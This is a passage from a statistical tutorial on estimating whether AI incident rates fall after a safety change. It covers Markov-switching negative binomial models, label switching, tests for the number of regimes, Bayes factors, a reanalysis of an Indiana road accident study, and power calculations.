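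These figures imply regimes that last about four and seven months, although the series contains only one switch and no return. The uniform prior has the same effect as observing one extra exit and one extra stay for each regime. The series contains no exit from the low-rate regime, so the only exit counted for that regime is the one the prior adds. The 95 per cent interval for its exit probability runs from 0.004 to 0.46, which corresponds to expected spells of about 20 years and two months respectively. The posterior mean length of a low-rate spell is infinite, because the posterior puts too much weight on exit probabilities near zero for the mean to be finite.

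| Prior for each exit probability | Posterior mean, leaving high | Posterior mean, leaving low | Chance that the low-rate regime lasts another 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = b = 1) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 33% |
| a = b = ½ | 0.21 | 0.08 | 55% |
| Mean 0.05 (a = 1, b = 19) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 67% |

A regulator who asks whether the improvement will last would be told "probably not" or "probably" depending on the row, even though the path is the same in all three. Malyshkina and colleagues could safely use the uniform prior because they had 260 weeks of data. Their estimates imply about 33 exits from the safer state, so one extra exit makes no practical difference.

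In a real analysis the regime path is also uncertain, and the priors on persistence and on α together determine which months count as a regime of their own. Month 5, for example, had 9 incidents, while the months before and after it had 22 and 29. If months 4 and 6 were in the high-rate regime, the odds that month 5 was a one-month quiet spell are the likelihood ratio for 9 incidents times the probability of two switches relative to none.

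| α | Likelihood ratio for 9 incidents | Odds with exit probabilities of 0.05 | Odds with exit probabilities of 0.25 and 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 43 | 0.12 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.007 | 0.16 |

An analyst whose priors favour small α and frequent switching would conclude that month 5 was probably in a quiet regime. If the priors favour more scatter or more persistent regimes, the same nine incidents look like an ordinary low month. Each brief regime in a sampled path also adds two exits, which raise the exit probabilities in the next step and make further brief regimes more likely.

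Wide priors do not avoid the problem. In Malyshkina's thesis, the prior on ln α is normal and centred on the estimate of ln α from a one-regime model. Its variance is ten times the square of that estimate or ten times the estimate's own variance, whichever is larger. In the running example, the one-regime estimate of α is 0.24, so ln α has a prior standard deviation of about 4.5. About 24 per cent of the prior probability then lies below α = 0.01, where the counts are practically Poisson, and 38 per cent lies above 1. Both ranges are implausible for incident data. Pooling counts from comparable systems, as Robinson and Smyth pooled counts across genes, would give a much better-founded prior.

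The prior on the gap between the rates affects the estimated size of the improvement more directly. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the switch is again known to come after month 6. If α = 0.2, the estimate from the counts is 0.69, with a standard error (SE) of 0.30. The posterior mean is this estimate multiplied by s²/(s² + SE²).

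| s | Fall in the rate, α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 48% | 47% | 45% |

The reported mean halved in every case. Setting s = 0.1 assumes that safety changes rarely move the rate by more than about a fifth, so the model attributes nearly all of the drop to scatter. That assumption may be reasonable for a routine update but not for a patch that closes a known jailbreak. Since the choice of s can change the estimated fall from 47 per cent to 7 per cent, anyone who publishes a result from this model should also publish the priors and show how the result changes under others that a critic might prefer.

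### Two labels for the same regimes

If the priors treat both regimes alike, swapping the labels "1" and "2" doesn't change the posterior, so it has two mirror-image peaks, one with rates of about 20 and 10 and the other with about 10 and 20. If the sampler moves freely between the peaks, both rates have a posterior mean of about 15, and every month has a probability of one half of being in each regime. These averages are correct for the arbitrary labels, but they can't be used to tell the regimes apart.

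The usual remedy is an ordering constraint, such as requiring regime 1 to have the higher rate. Malyshkina and colleagues instead ordered the exit probabilities, so that their first state is always the more common one. This worked because the two probabilities, 0.16 and 0.63 a week, were far apart. In the running example, with the uniform prior and a known switch after month 6, the same constraint would mislabel the regimes in 27 per cent of posterior draws, because the low-rate regime has the higher exit probability in those draws.

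Ordering the rates suits a safety question better, but it can create a false gap. Suppose the expected count was 15 all year and the two rates have identical posteriors, each centred on 15 with a standard deviation of 3.2, as six months of data with α = 0.2 would give. If the analyst sorts each pair of draws with the larger first, the larger values average 16.8 and the smaller ones 13.2, an apparent reduction of 21 per cent between regimes that do not differ. Sorting makes every gap positive, so an interval for the gap can never include a rise, and an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of two regimes.

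Relabelling assigns the regime labels after the sampler has finished. In 2000, Stephens proposed choosing the labels of each draw so that its probabilities of regime membership are as close as possible to the average over all draws. Frühwirth-Schnatter's 2001 method shuffles the labels at random after every sweep, so the sampler visits both peaks equally often. The analyst then plots the draws and looks for a constraint that separates the clusters they form. If the plot shows only one cluster, no constraint will separate the regimes, and the data probably do not support two.

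Each sweep assigns every month a regime and hence an expected count, so we can compute the ratio of the average expected count after the safety change to the average before it. This ratio can be above or below one, and swapping the regime labels doesn't change it. It is also more useful to a regulator than quantities that depend on the labels, because it describes what happened at the date of the change, whichever regimes produced it.

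### Checking the sampler and the model

The analyst should run several chains from different starting points before trusting the estimates. The convergence statistic R-hat is the square root of the variance of all the draws pooled, divided by the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. Malyshkina and colleagues ran eight chains, typically of 3 million draws each, and their largest R-hat was about 1.01. Textbooks long accepted values up to 1.10, but in 2021 Vehtari and colleagues recommended a limit of 1.01 for an improved version of the statistic.

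Successive draws are correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent draws. If each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and the correlation decays geometrically, 10,000 draws contain only about as much information as 526 independent ones. *A Hybrid NUTS-Gibbs Sampler with State Space Marginalization* fitted a model of panic attacks to daily records from psychiatric patients, using four chains of 8,000 iterations. For the overall frequency of attacks, the draws were equivalent to 291 independent ones and R-hat was 1.02, although most other parameters converged very well. The paper attributes this to the rarity of the attacks. An analyst of AI incidents who sees the same pattern in the exit probabilities should likewise suspect too few switches before suspecting the software.

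R-hat can also be too high or too low. If two of four chains settle on 20 for the first rate and 10 for the second, and the other two settle on the reverse, R-hat for the first rate is about 2, even though all four found the same regimes. If all four chains start from a path with one switch, they may all miss the alternating reading, in which months 2, 4 and 6 were isolated bad months, and still give an R-hat near 1. Some chains should therefore start from the alternating path.

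Simulation-based calibration tests whether the program computes the posterior correctly. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates twelve counts from them, fits the model and ranks each true value among the posterior draws. If the program is correct, every rank should be about equally common after many repetitions. The program's intervals are too narrow if true values fall too often at the extremes, and too wide if they fall too often in the middle. The analyst must label the regimes by the same rule in the simulation and the fit. Malyshkina and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind and found that their code recovered the models behind artificial accident data.

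A program can pass this test even if the data carry no information, because a posterior identical to the prior is perfectly calibrated. The analyst should therefore also compare the width of each posterior with that of its prior. The exit probability of the low-rate regime has a standard deviation of 0.29 under its uniform prior and 0.12 under the posterior, mostly because the data rule out very short spells.

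The last check is to fit the same model, with the same priors, to simulated series that have a constant mean of 15, the scatter estimated from the real counts, and the same length and exposure as the real series. Apparent regimes will be common. With α = 0.2, about 16 per cent of simulated months have 7 incidents or fewer, and about 22 per cent of years contain two such months in a row. Two months with exactly 7 incidents raise the filter's probability of the low-rate regime from 0.5 to 0.92, above the 0.87 that the running example reaches in month 12. A full fit can also adjust the rates and α to suit chance patterns in each series, so only the simulations can show how often it reports a fall as large as the one in the real data. The analyst should then repeat the check with noise that persists from month to month, because a series with slow drift and no regimes will produce convincing quiet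 spells even more often.

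## Testing two regimes against one

With means of 20 and 10 and α = 0.2, the two-regime model gives the running example a log-likelihood of −40.6. A single negative binomial distribution with a mean of 15 and the same α also gives −40.6. The twelve counts are therefore about as probable under a constant rate as under two regimes. The filter's probability of 0.87 for the low-rate regime in month 12 depends on the assumption that two regimes exist.

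Other two-regime models fit better. The alternating version, with Poisson means of 27 and 11, reaches −38.3. But it also has more parameters, and extra parameters improve the fit even when they describe nothing real. Statisticians usually compare such models with a likelihood-ratio test, but its standard form doesn't work here.

### Why the likelihood-ratio test fails

The test statistic is twice the difference between the two maximum log-likelihoods, or about 4.5. If the simpler model is true and certain conditions hold, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each restriction that the simpler model imposes. The number of restrictions is not clear here. Having a single regime makes the two rates equal, which is one restriction, but it also makes the two transition probabilities irrelevant, which might add two more. Neither the p-value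 with one degree of freedom (0.03) nor the p-value with three (0.21) is valid.

*MSTest* (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2024) sets out which conditions for the chi-square result fail in this test. The result assumes that the log-likelihood falls in every direction from its peak. If there is only one regime, changing the transition probabilities does not change the probability of the counts, so the log-likelihood is flat in those directions. Fitting the two-regime model then selects the pattern of switching that best matches the noise, which makes large values of the likelihood-ratio statistic more common than the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom predicts.

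The surface is also flat in another direction. Suppose the true rate is constant, and an analyst moves the two regime rates slightly apart while keeping their average the same. The distribution of the counts changes only in proportion to the square of the gap, so the log-likelihood has no slope at a gap of zero, whatever the data. Standard theory measures the information in the data about a parameter by how much this slope varies between samples. Here the slope is zero in every sample, so the measured information is also zero.

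*Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) shows that when observations are normally distributed, a small gap between the regimes' means looks much like a larger variance. In the hardest cases, the smallest gap that a test can detect shrinks in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary parameter. Counts pose a similar problem, because a small gap between the regimes' rates looks much like a larger dispersion parameter α.

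Finally, some parameters lie at the edge of their permitted range. A chain that never enters its second regime is also a one-regime model. Its probability of entering that regime is exactly zero, and the second rate could be anything. The chi-square result requires that estimates can fall on either side of the true value, and at an edge they can't. In the running example, the alternating model has two parameters at an edge, α and the chance of staying in the high-rate regime, which are both zero.

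### The replacement tests and their costs

*The Likelihood Ratio Test under Nonstandard Conditions* (Hansen, 1992) gives a bound on the distribution of the likelihood ratio statistic that doesn't require the usual conditions. The method computes a standardised likelihood ratio at each point on a grid of possible values for the second regime's parameters and the transition probabilities, and takes the largest. Because the result is a bound, the test is conservative and may miss real regimes. The grid also grows quickly with the number of parameters. If the mean and variance both switch, it covers four parameters, and 20 values of each make 160,000 combinations.

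The test could not reject a single regime when applied to Hamilton's model of US output. Hansen found strong evidence for a different model, in which the economy still switches between states but each quarter's state is independent of the last. A bad quarter in that model doesn't help predict the next one, so the states are more like shocks than recessions.

Garcia (1995), in *Asymptotic Null Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test in Markov Switching Models*, searches over only the two transition probabilities and derives critical values instead of a bound. These values are considerably higher than the chi-square values. The derivation excludes transition probabilities of zero and one, and it avoids the missing slope by assuming that the filter assigns a fixed share of the observations to each regime. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour leave the test out of their software, partly because other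 theorists doubt that its central claim holds for Markov switching.

Cho and White's 2007 test accounts for the edges of the parameter range, which the two earlier tests did not. It treats the observations as a mixture of two distributions and ignores their order. Carter and Steigerwald later showed that this can give inconsistent estimates when each observation also depends directly on earlier ones. The incident model has no such dependence, so that objection doesn't apply. But ignoring order still discards most of the information that distinguishes lasting regimes from independent noise.

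The test that Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger published in 2014 takes much less computation, because it requires fitting only the one-regime model. It checks whether deviations from that fit are larger than the model implies, and whether deviations close together in time tend to have the same sign. According to Kasahara and Shimotsu, this test has no power in the hardest cases described above, where the likelihood-ratio test still has some.

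The most practical option for a short series of counts is the *parametric bootstrap*. The analyst fits the one-regime model to the real series, simulates many series from it, then fits both models to each simulated series and records the likelihood-ratio statistic. The p-value is the share of all the statistics, real and simulated, that are at least as large as the real one. If 4 of 99 simulated statistics are at least that large, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that this works in large samples, including for hidden Markov models.

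Twelve counts are a small sample, and the simulated series depend on an α that the analyst knows only roughly. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour describe a maximised version of the test, which repeats the simulation over a range of plausible values of α and keeps the largest p-value. In principle, this limits false alarms at any sample size. With 99 simulated series, 20 starting points for each fit and ten values of α, the test takes about 20,000 two-regime fits, which a computer can easily do for series of twelve values. Their software simulates only normally distributed data, so an analyst of incident counts would have to program the test.

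The result of a test also depends on which regimes it allows. Qu and Zhuo's version (2021) requires p_HH + p_LL to exceed one by some margin, which rules out the alternating reading of the running example. An analyst who wants that restriction should impose it before seeing the counts.

Much of this difficulty disappears when the analyst knows the date of the safety change and tests only whether the rate differed before and after it. The model then has one extra parameter and no transition probabilities. Its maximum log-likelihood is −37.2, so the statistic is about 6.7, with a chi-square p-value of 0.009. This p-value is probably too small, because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate α in short series. A permutation test does not require an estimate of α. Of the 924 ways to choose six of the twelve counts, only 16 give a total of 60 or less. A fall this large would therefore occur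 by chance 1.7 per cent of the time, and a difference this large in either direction 3.5 per cent. The test assumes that every order of the counts is equally likely, so it is still unreliable if the noise persists or if the developer acts after a bad spell.

### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* is the number of times more probable the data are under one model than under another, where each probability is an average over the model's prior. This average, called the *marginal likelihood*, is

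m = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ,

where L is the likelihood and π the prior density of the parameters θ. Unlike the likelihood-ratio test, it doesn't need a dome-shaped peak or an interior estimate. It also penalises unnecessary parameters automatically, since a model that spreads its prior over many poor values has a low average.

The size of the penalty depends on the prior. The simpler comparison is between a change after month 6 and no change, with α = 0.2. As before, the log of the ratio between the two rates has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s.

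| s | Bayes factor in favour of a change |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.4 |

With s = 10, a thousandfold change in the rate is unremarkable under the prior. The observed halving then counts as evidence against a change, because the model with a change puts so little prior probability on modest changes. A wide prior is fairly harmless for estimating a rate, but not for comparing models.

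Computing m is the other difficulty. The harmonic-mean formula needs only the posterior draws that MCMC has already produced, and it relies on the fact that the average of 1/L over the posterior is exactly 1/m. Multiplying 1/L by the posterior density Lπ/m gives π/m, so each region of parameter values contributes to that average in proportion to its prior probability. The formula fails because the sampler visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability instead.

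Suppose one parameter has a prior centred on its estimate and ten times as wide as its standard error. About 62 per cent of the average should come from values more than five standard errors away, but the sampler produces such a value only about once in two million draws. A typical run misses nearly all of them, so its estimate of 1/m is too low and its estimate of m is too high. If a run does include one, that draw can dominate the total. The estimate in this example has infinite variance, so the usual error bars are not valid, and the errors multiply when there are many parameters.

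*Bridge sampling* avoids the problem by also drawing from a convenient distribution g whose density is known exactly, such as a normal distribution fitted to the posterior draws. For almost any function h,

m = (average of hLπ over draws from g) / (average of hg over posterior draws).

With equal numbers of draws, the best choice is h = 1/(Lπ/m + g). This formula contains m, so the computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the estimate settles. With this h, no term in the upper average can exceed m and none in the lower average can exceed 1, so a rare draw cannot dominate. If the filter sums out the path of regimes, g has to cover only five parameters. It must cover both mirror-image labellings of the regimes, because covering only one would halve the estimate of m. For a series as short as twelve counts, an analyst can check the estimate by averaging the likelihood over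 several hundred thousand draws from the prior.

### How a wrong distribution creates regimes

Information criteria are a quicker way to compare the models. For a model with K free parameters, N observations and a maximum log-likelihood of LL, the Akaike criterion (AIC) is 2K − 2LL and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) is K ln N − 2LL. Lower values are better. Both criteria are weakly justified here because their derivations rely on the same regularity conditions as the chi-square test.

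| Model of the running example | K | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Poisson rate | 1 | −50.6 | 103 | 104 |
| Two Poisson regimes, alternating | 4 | −38.3 | 85 | 87 |
| One negative binomial regime | 2 | −40.6 | 85 | 86 |
| Two negative binomial regimes | 5 | −38.3 | 87 | 89 |
| Negative binomial, one change after month 6 | 3 | −37.2 | 80 | 82 |

If only Poisson models are compared, adding a second regime improves AIC by 18 points, which looks like overwhelming support for it. Adding a dispersion parameter to the single-regime model improves AIC almost as much, so the second regime helped mostly because the Poisson distribution was too narrow for the data.

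The same thing can happen with the negative binomial if real incident counts have a longer tail than it allows. A month in which one flaw harms thousands of users may then get its own regime. A longer series would not help, because the improvement in fit grows with its length, while the penalty stays fixed under AIC and grows only logarithmically under BIC. In simulations from the 2017 study *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, standard criteria tended to choose more states than were meaningful when the fitted model missed some feature of the data.

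Predictive checks can show which feature of the data a fitted model misses. The analyst simulates series from the model and compares them with the real one on a chosen measure, which determines what the check tests. The largest monthly count tests the tail of the distribution, while the correlation between neighbouring months or the length of the longest quiet spell tests for persistence. The sum of squared errors doesn't test either very well.

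### The Indiana road study

The main precedent for a Markov-switching negative binomial model is Malyshkina and colleagues' 2009 study of weekly accident counts on 335 Indiana road segments from 1995 to 1999. They fitted three main models: a one-state model, a restricted two-state model in which only the baseline rate and α switch, and a full two-state model in which the effects of road features, traffic and season also switch.

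| | One state | Restricted, safer / less safe | Full, safer / less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per segment per week | 0.066 | 0.056 / 0.144 | 0.053 / 0.113 |
| α | 0.97 | 0.54 / 1.24 | 0.44 / 1.16 |
| Weekly chance of leaving the state | – | 0.093 / 0.651 | 0.158 / 0.627 |
| Share of weeks in the state | – | 87% / 13% | 80% / 20% |
| Log marginal likelihood | −16108.6 | −15850.2 | −15809.4 |

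In the full model, the less safe state has about twice as many accidents, roughly 38 a week across all segments compared with 18. The weekly probability of being in that state has a correlation of 0.60 with snowfall, −0.52 with temperature and only 0.14 with summer rain. Winter raises the accident rate by about 16 per cent in the one-state model, but its separate effect is indistinguishable from zero in the restricted model because the less safe state already accounts for it.

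Weather does not fully explain the two states. They remained when Malyshkina and colleagues added all their weather variables to the full model, and the weekly state probabilities had a correlation of about 0.9 with the earlier estimates. They suggest that drivers, and perhaps maintenance crews, adjust too slowly to bad conditions. Letting the chance of switching differ between winter and the rest of the year did not improve the model, though the data contained only five winters.

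Two companion papers extend the approach. Malyshkina and Mannering (2008) modelled the severity of injuries in accidents and again found that the rarer state was associated with bad weather. In *Zero-state Markov switching count-data models*, Malyshkina and Mannering (2008) used yearly counts of the same 5,769 accidents and let each road segment switch separately between two states, one with virtually no accidents. This model fitted better than standard zero-inflated models. However, each segment has its own two transition probabilities and only five yearly counts, so most of the estimated probabilities must depend heavily on the prior.

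### How strong the Indiana evidence is

Subtracting the log marginal likelihoods gives Bayes factors over the single-state model of e^258 for the restricted model and e^299 for the full one. All these numbers come from the harmonic-mean formula.

Two of the published intervals have problems. For the restricted model, both the preprint and Malyshkina's thesis give a 95 per cent interval of −15849.5 to −15840.1, which excludes the estimate of −15850.2. This may be a misprint, but the method could also produce it. The intervals come from repeated subsamples, each with a hundredth as many draws as the full run. If one or two draws with very low likelihoods dominate the full average, most subsamples miss them and give higher values. The interval for the full model's log-likelihood is certainly wrong, because its upper limit of −15672.9 is above the highest value in the whole simulation, −15744.8.

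A rough calculation from the published table indicates the size of the error. The log marginal likelihood equals the posterior average of the log-likelihood minus a penalty for how far the posterior is from the prior. When the posterior is roughly normal and much narrower than the prior, the penalty for each parameter is at least the log of the ratio of prior width to posterior width, minus a half. The one-state model has 26 parameters with very wide priors, and its total penalty is at least 55. Since the average log-likelihood is −16097.2, the log marginal likelihood should be about −16150 or lower. The harmonic mean estimate was too high by about 40 log units, although its interval was only five units wide.

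The evidence still clearly favours two states over one. The restricted model's average log-likelihood is 275 higher than the one-state model's. From this we subtract perhaps 20 for its extra parameters and about 92 for its sequence of 260 weekly states, because a typical sequence has a prior probability of about e^−92 at the estimated transition probabilities. The remaining advantage is around 160, much less than 258 but still decisive. The further gain of 41 from the restricted to the full model is less certain, because it is about as large as the error just found in the method.

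The study's other comparisons share some of these weaknesses. It reports that AIC and BIC strongly favour two states, but the log-likelihoods treat the state of every week as known, and the parameter count omits those 260 states. The goodness-of-fit test gives p-values of 0.70, 0.73 and 0.65 for the three models, so even the much less probable one-state model passes easily. The test sums squared errors over individual segments and weeks, so it is barely affected by accidents rising and falling together across all the segments. A check on the weekly totals would probably have detected this.

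### A lasting regime or a weekly shock

The one-state model has no weekly state shared by all segments. Each segment's random variation is independent and most of it averages out across Indiana, so the model has almost no way to produce a week that is bad everywhere. The large Bayes factor shows that such weeks exist, but it doesn't show that there are exactly two kinds of week or that bad weeks persist.

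The estimates suggest that the states hardly persist. The weekly chance of leaving the less safe state is 0.627, so it lasts 1.6 weeks on average. A less safe week raises the chance that the next week is also less safe from 16 to 37 per cent, and the effect almost vanishes after another week or two. Even if we could observe the states, allowing for this persistence would improve the log-probability of their 260-week sequence by only about 6. Nearly all of the evidence for two regimes would remain if each week's state were drawn independently, as in the model that Hansen preferred for US output.

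A *random weekly effect* would be a natural alternative to the two states. It multiplies the rates of all segments by a common factor, drawn afresh each week from a continuous distribution. If that factor had a variance of about 0.13, it would reproduce the spread in weekly totals that the two states imply. Malyshkina and colleagues did not fit such a model, so their results don't show which would fit better. The weekly effect would probably capture most of the improvement over the one-state model, because most of it comes from letting the segments' rates rise and fall together. Unlike a simple weekly effect, the full two-state model also lets the associations between road characteristics and accidents differ by state. The share of trucks in traffic, for example, has a much stronger association with accidents in the less safe state.

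Comparing the two models would take care because neither is a special case of the other. Mannering, Shankar and Bhat (2016), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity and the Statistical Analysis of Highway Accident Data*, point out that this often rules out a standard likelihood-ratio test between rival models of hidden variation. They consider Markov switching a very powerful tool but judge no approach clearly superior, since the best one depends on the data. Analysts could compare the two directly with bridge sampling or by testing how well each predicts weeks left out of the fit.

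The distinction matters even more for a single AI system. The Indiana data include counts from 335 segments each week, so variation shared by all the segments can be separated from variation specific to each one. A single AI system provides only one count a month, so a random monthly effect is the same as the factor v that already produces the negative binomial distribution. The alternative missing from the Indiana study is therefore the ordinary one-regime model of the running example, which fits the twelve counts as well as the model with regimes of 20 and 10.

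## How long a real improvement takes to show

When a repair lowers the incident rate, each later month adds some evidence of the improvement. The less evidence a month adds on average, the longer a developer or regulator has to wait, and overdispersed counts add little.

### Evidence per month

Each month, the filter multiplies the odds of the low-rate regime by the likelihood ratio for that month's count. On a logarithmic scale these multiplications become additions, measured in *nats*. One nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. With means of 20 and 10 and α = 0.2, a count of Y adds

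ln(g_L/g_H) = 5 ln(5/3) − Y ln(6/5) = 2.55 − 0.182Y.

If the rate has halved from 20 incidents a month to 10, each month of data adds an average of 0.73 nats of evidence for the drop under the negative binomial model with α = 0.2. Under a Poisson model, a month with Y incidents adds 10 − 0.693Y nats, which averages 3.07. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 3.0 nats, which is about four months of data under the negative binomial model and one month under the Poisson model.

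The standard deviation of one month's contribution is 1.0 nats, which is larger than the average contribution. Six months after a real halving, the total averages 4.4 nats, but it is still below 3 in about 27 per cent of cases. The last six months of the running example have exactly the expected 60 incidents, so they add 4.4 nats, or odds of 80 to 1 for a mean of 10 against a mean of 20. A relapse would show sooner, because if the rate doubled from 10 back to 20, the average month would add 1.09 nats in favour of the high-rate regime.

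### Why more use hardly helps

A system with more users has more incidents, and under a Poisson model the evidence grows in proportion. With a variance of μ + αμ² it does not. If the expected count falls from μ to μ/2, the average evidence per month is

D = (1/α) ln[(1 + αμ)/(1 + αμ/2)] − (μ/2) ln[2(1 + αμ/2)/(1 + αμ)].

As μ grows, D approaches (ln 2 − ½)/α, which is 0.97 nats when α = 0.2.

| Expected count before the halving | Nats per month, α = 0.2 | Nats per month, Poisson |
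|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 3.07 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 30.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 307 |

At 2,000 incidents a month, nearly all the scatter comes from the random factor v, and more use does not reduce that scatter. A month with 1,000 incidents could mean that the rate has halved or that v happened to be 0.5.

The ceiling is inversely proportional to α, so it rises to 1.9 nats if α = 0.1 and drops to 0.48 if α = 0.4. An analyst who can explain part of the scatter, for example with a dated log of jailbreaks, therefore gains more than one who gets a hundred times as many incidents. Counting by week saves waiting for the month to end, but it doesn't raise the ceiling. If v takes a new value each week, a monthly α of 0.2 corresponds to a weekly α of about 0.8, and four weeks add the same 0.73 nats as one month.

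Independent deployments help because their evidence adds up. If ten systems each average 20 incidents a month, each with its own v, and all their rates halve, together they provide 7.3 nats of evidence a month, compared with 0.94 for one system with ten times the use. But ten products built on the same model are not independent, since one jailbreak can affect them all in the same week.

Clinical trials get their independent units by recruiting patients. Mütze, Glimm and colleagues (2017), in *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes*, plan a trial to detect a 30 per cent fall in hospital admissions for heart failure. It needs 1,956 patients over four years, and no regulator has that many independent AI systems to study. Following the same patients for longer adds less and less information, because each patient has a lasting tendency towards more or fewer admissions.

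### Comparing before and after a known date

The calculations so far assume that both rates are known. In practice the analyst usually knows the date of the safety change and has to estimate the rates from n months on each side of it. As in the earlier comparison of the two halves of the year, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates has a variance of

(1/μ₀ + 1/μ₁ + 2α)/n,

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the expected counts before and after. The planning formula of Mütze and colleagues reduces to this when every unit has the same exposure. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the analyst needs

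n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/μ₀ + 1/μ₁ + 2α) / [ln(μ₁/μ₀)]².

The table gives n for a system that averaged 20 incidents a month before the change and for one used a hundred times as much.

| True fall in the rate | Months on each side, α = 0.2 | With 100 times the use | Poisson, original use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 32 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 81 | 63 | 18 |
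| 10% | 357 | 284 | 75 |

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the incident rate, an analyst needs about 9 months of data on each side of the change. A 30 per cent fall needs about 32 months on each side, and a 10 per cent fall, which many developers would be pleased with, needs about 30 years. An analyst who trusted the Poisson model would plan for only 3 months for the halving and 8 for the 30 per cent fall. The running example, whose drop was 2.3 standard errors, has six months on each side, which is too few to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a halving.

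A long record from before the change shortens the wait after it. With two years of earlier counts, a halving of the incident rate takes about 6 months to detect, and if the old rate is known almost exactly, it takes about 5. If the total length of the series is fixed, a change is easier to detect near the middle. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) found that only larger effects could be detected when the change came a third or two-thirds of the way through.

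Studies of this kind seldom calculate their statistical power. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* (Beard, Brown and Shahab, 2025) reports that many researchers rely on a rule of thumb of at least 50 to 100 periods, and objects that the rule doesn't account for the scatter in the data or the size of the effect. In our example, 50 months would be more than enough to detect a halving but far too few to detect a fall of a fifth.

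### Trends, unknown dates and returns

Comparing two averages is the simplest form of *interrupted time series* analysis, in which a regression allows the outcome to jump at a known date. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*, use a fuller version for counts:

ln μ_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X_t + β₃(t − t₀)X_t + γ ln(Y_(t−1) + 1).

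The indicator X_t is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and t₀ is the date of the change. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in trend, while γ lets last month's count affect this month's.

A steady decline and a drop in the middle of a series look alike, so including the trend terms roughly quadruples the variance of the estimated jump. Detecting a halving would then take about 36 months on each side instead of 9. The running example has almost no trend within either half, so the estimated drop hardly changes, but its standard error roughly doubles, which leaves the drop about 1.2 standard errors from zero instead of 2.3. Leaving out the trend is safe only if the counts were not already falling before the repair, and six scattered counts are too few to tell.

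Liu and colleagues estimated power by simulating 200 series for each setting. With α = 0.5, a combined change of one log unit in level and trend, and no dependence on the previous count, they detected the change in 49 per cent of series with 24 observations and 96 per cent of those with 48. They detected a change in only 31 per cent of Poisson series with 24 observations, although it should be easier to detect in those series. The percentages for short series therefore probably depend as much on the simulation settings and how the test behaves as on the scatter.

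The change-point model in Chib's *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (1998) can be used without knowing when a change happened. It is a hidden Markov model in which each regime either continues or is replaced by a new one. Suppose the running example had exactly one change, from a mean of 20 to a mean of 10, and every date was equally likely beforehand. The probability that the change came immediately after month 6 is then 0.45, and the probability that it came immediately after month 6, 7 or 8 is 0.78.

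Not knowing when the change happened weakens the evidence for it. The counts are 80 times as probable under a change after month 6 as under a steady mean of 20. Averaging over all eleven possible dates lowers that ratio to 16. The difference is 1.6 nats, about as much evidence as two months of data provide.

A switching model can use the date of a safety change if its transition probabilities depend on that change. Raising the chance of a switch in that month from 5 to 50 per cent multiplies the prior odds of a switch by 19. This adds 2.9 nats to the log odds, as much as four months of counts after a real halving of the incident rate, so a regulator has good reason to set this probability itself.

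The methods also differ in what they assume about a return to the old rate.

| Method | Date of the change | Return to the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with a step | Known | Never |
| Chib's change-point model | Unknown | Only as a further change to a new regime |
| Markov switching | Unknown | Possible every month, with a constant chance |
| Switching that depends on the safety change | Probable at the known date | Possible, and the change may also make it less likely |
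| Control chart | Unknown | Not modelled, so a second chart has to watch for it |

If users find a way around a new filter after four months, a step regression averages the good and bad months and estimates a smaller, permanent improvement. Beard and colleagues' software can instead simulate a *pulse*, an effect that ends after a set number of periods, but the analyst has to choose its length. The switching model can detect the relapse without the analyst specifying its date, but it has to estimate the chance of relapse from very few events. A step regression is usually better for testing whether the rate fell at a known date. The switching model is more useful when nobody knows the date or when the improvement may not last.

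### What repeated looking does to false alarms

Developers and regulators look at the counts every month and rarely wait for a planned end date. Each look is another chance to mistake noise for an improvement. If an analyst tests accumulating data at the 5 per cent level on five equally spaced occasions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent.

One solution is to set the number of looks beforehand and divide the 5 per cent between them. With one look when half the information is in and another at the end, an O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a difference of 2.96 standard errors at the first look and 1.97 at the second. A Pocock rule requires about 2.16 and 2.20. The O'Brien–Fleming rule suits a regulator worried about premature announcements, because it makes it very hard to declare success early and barely raises the final threshold above the 1.96 required with a single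 look.

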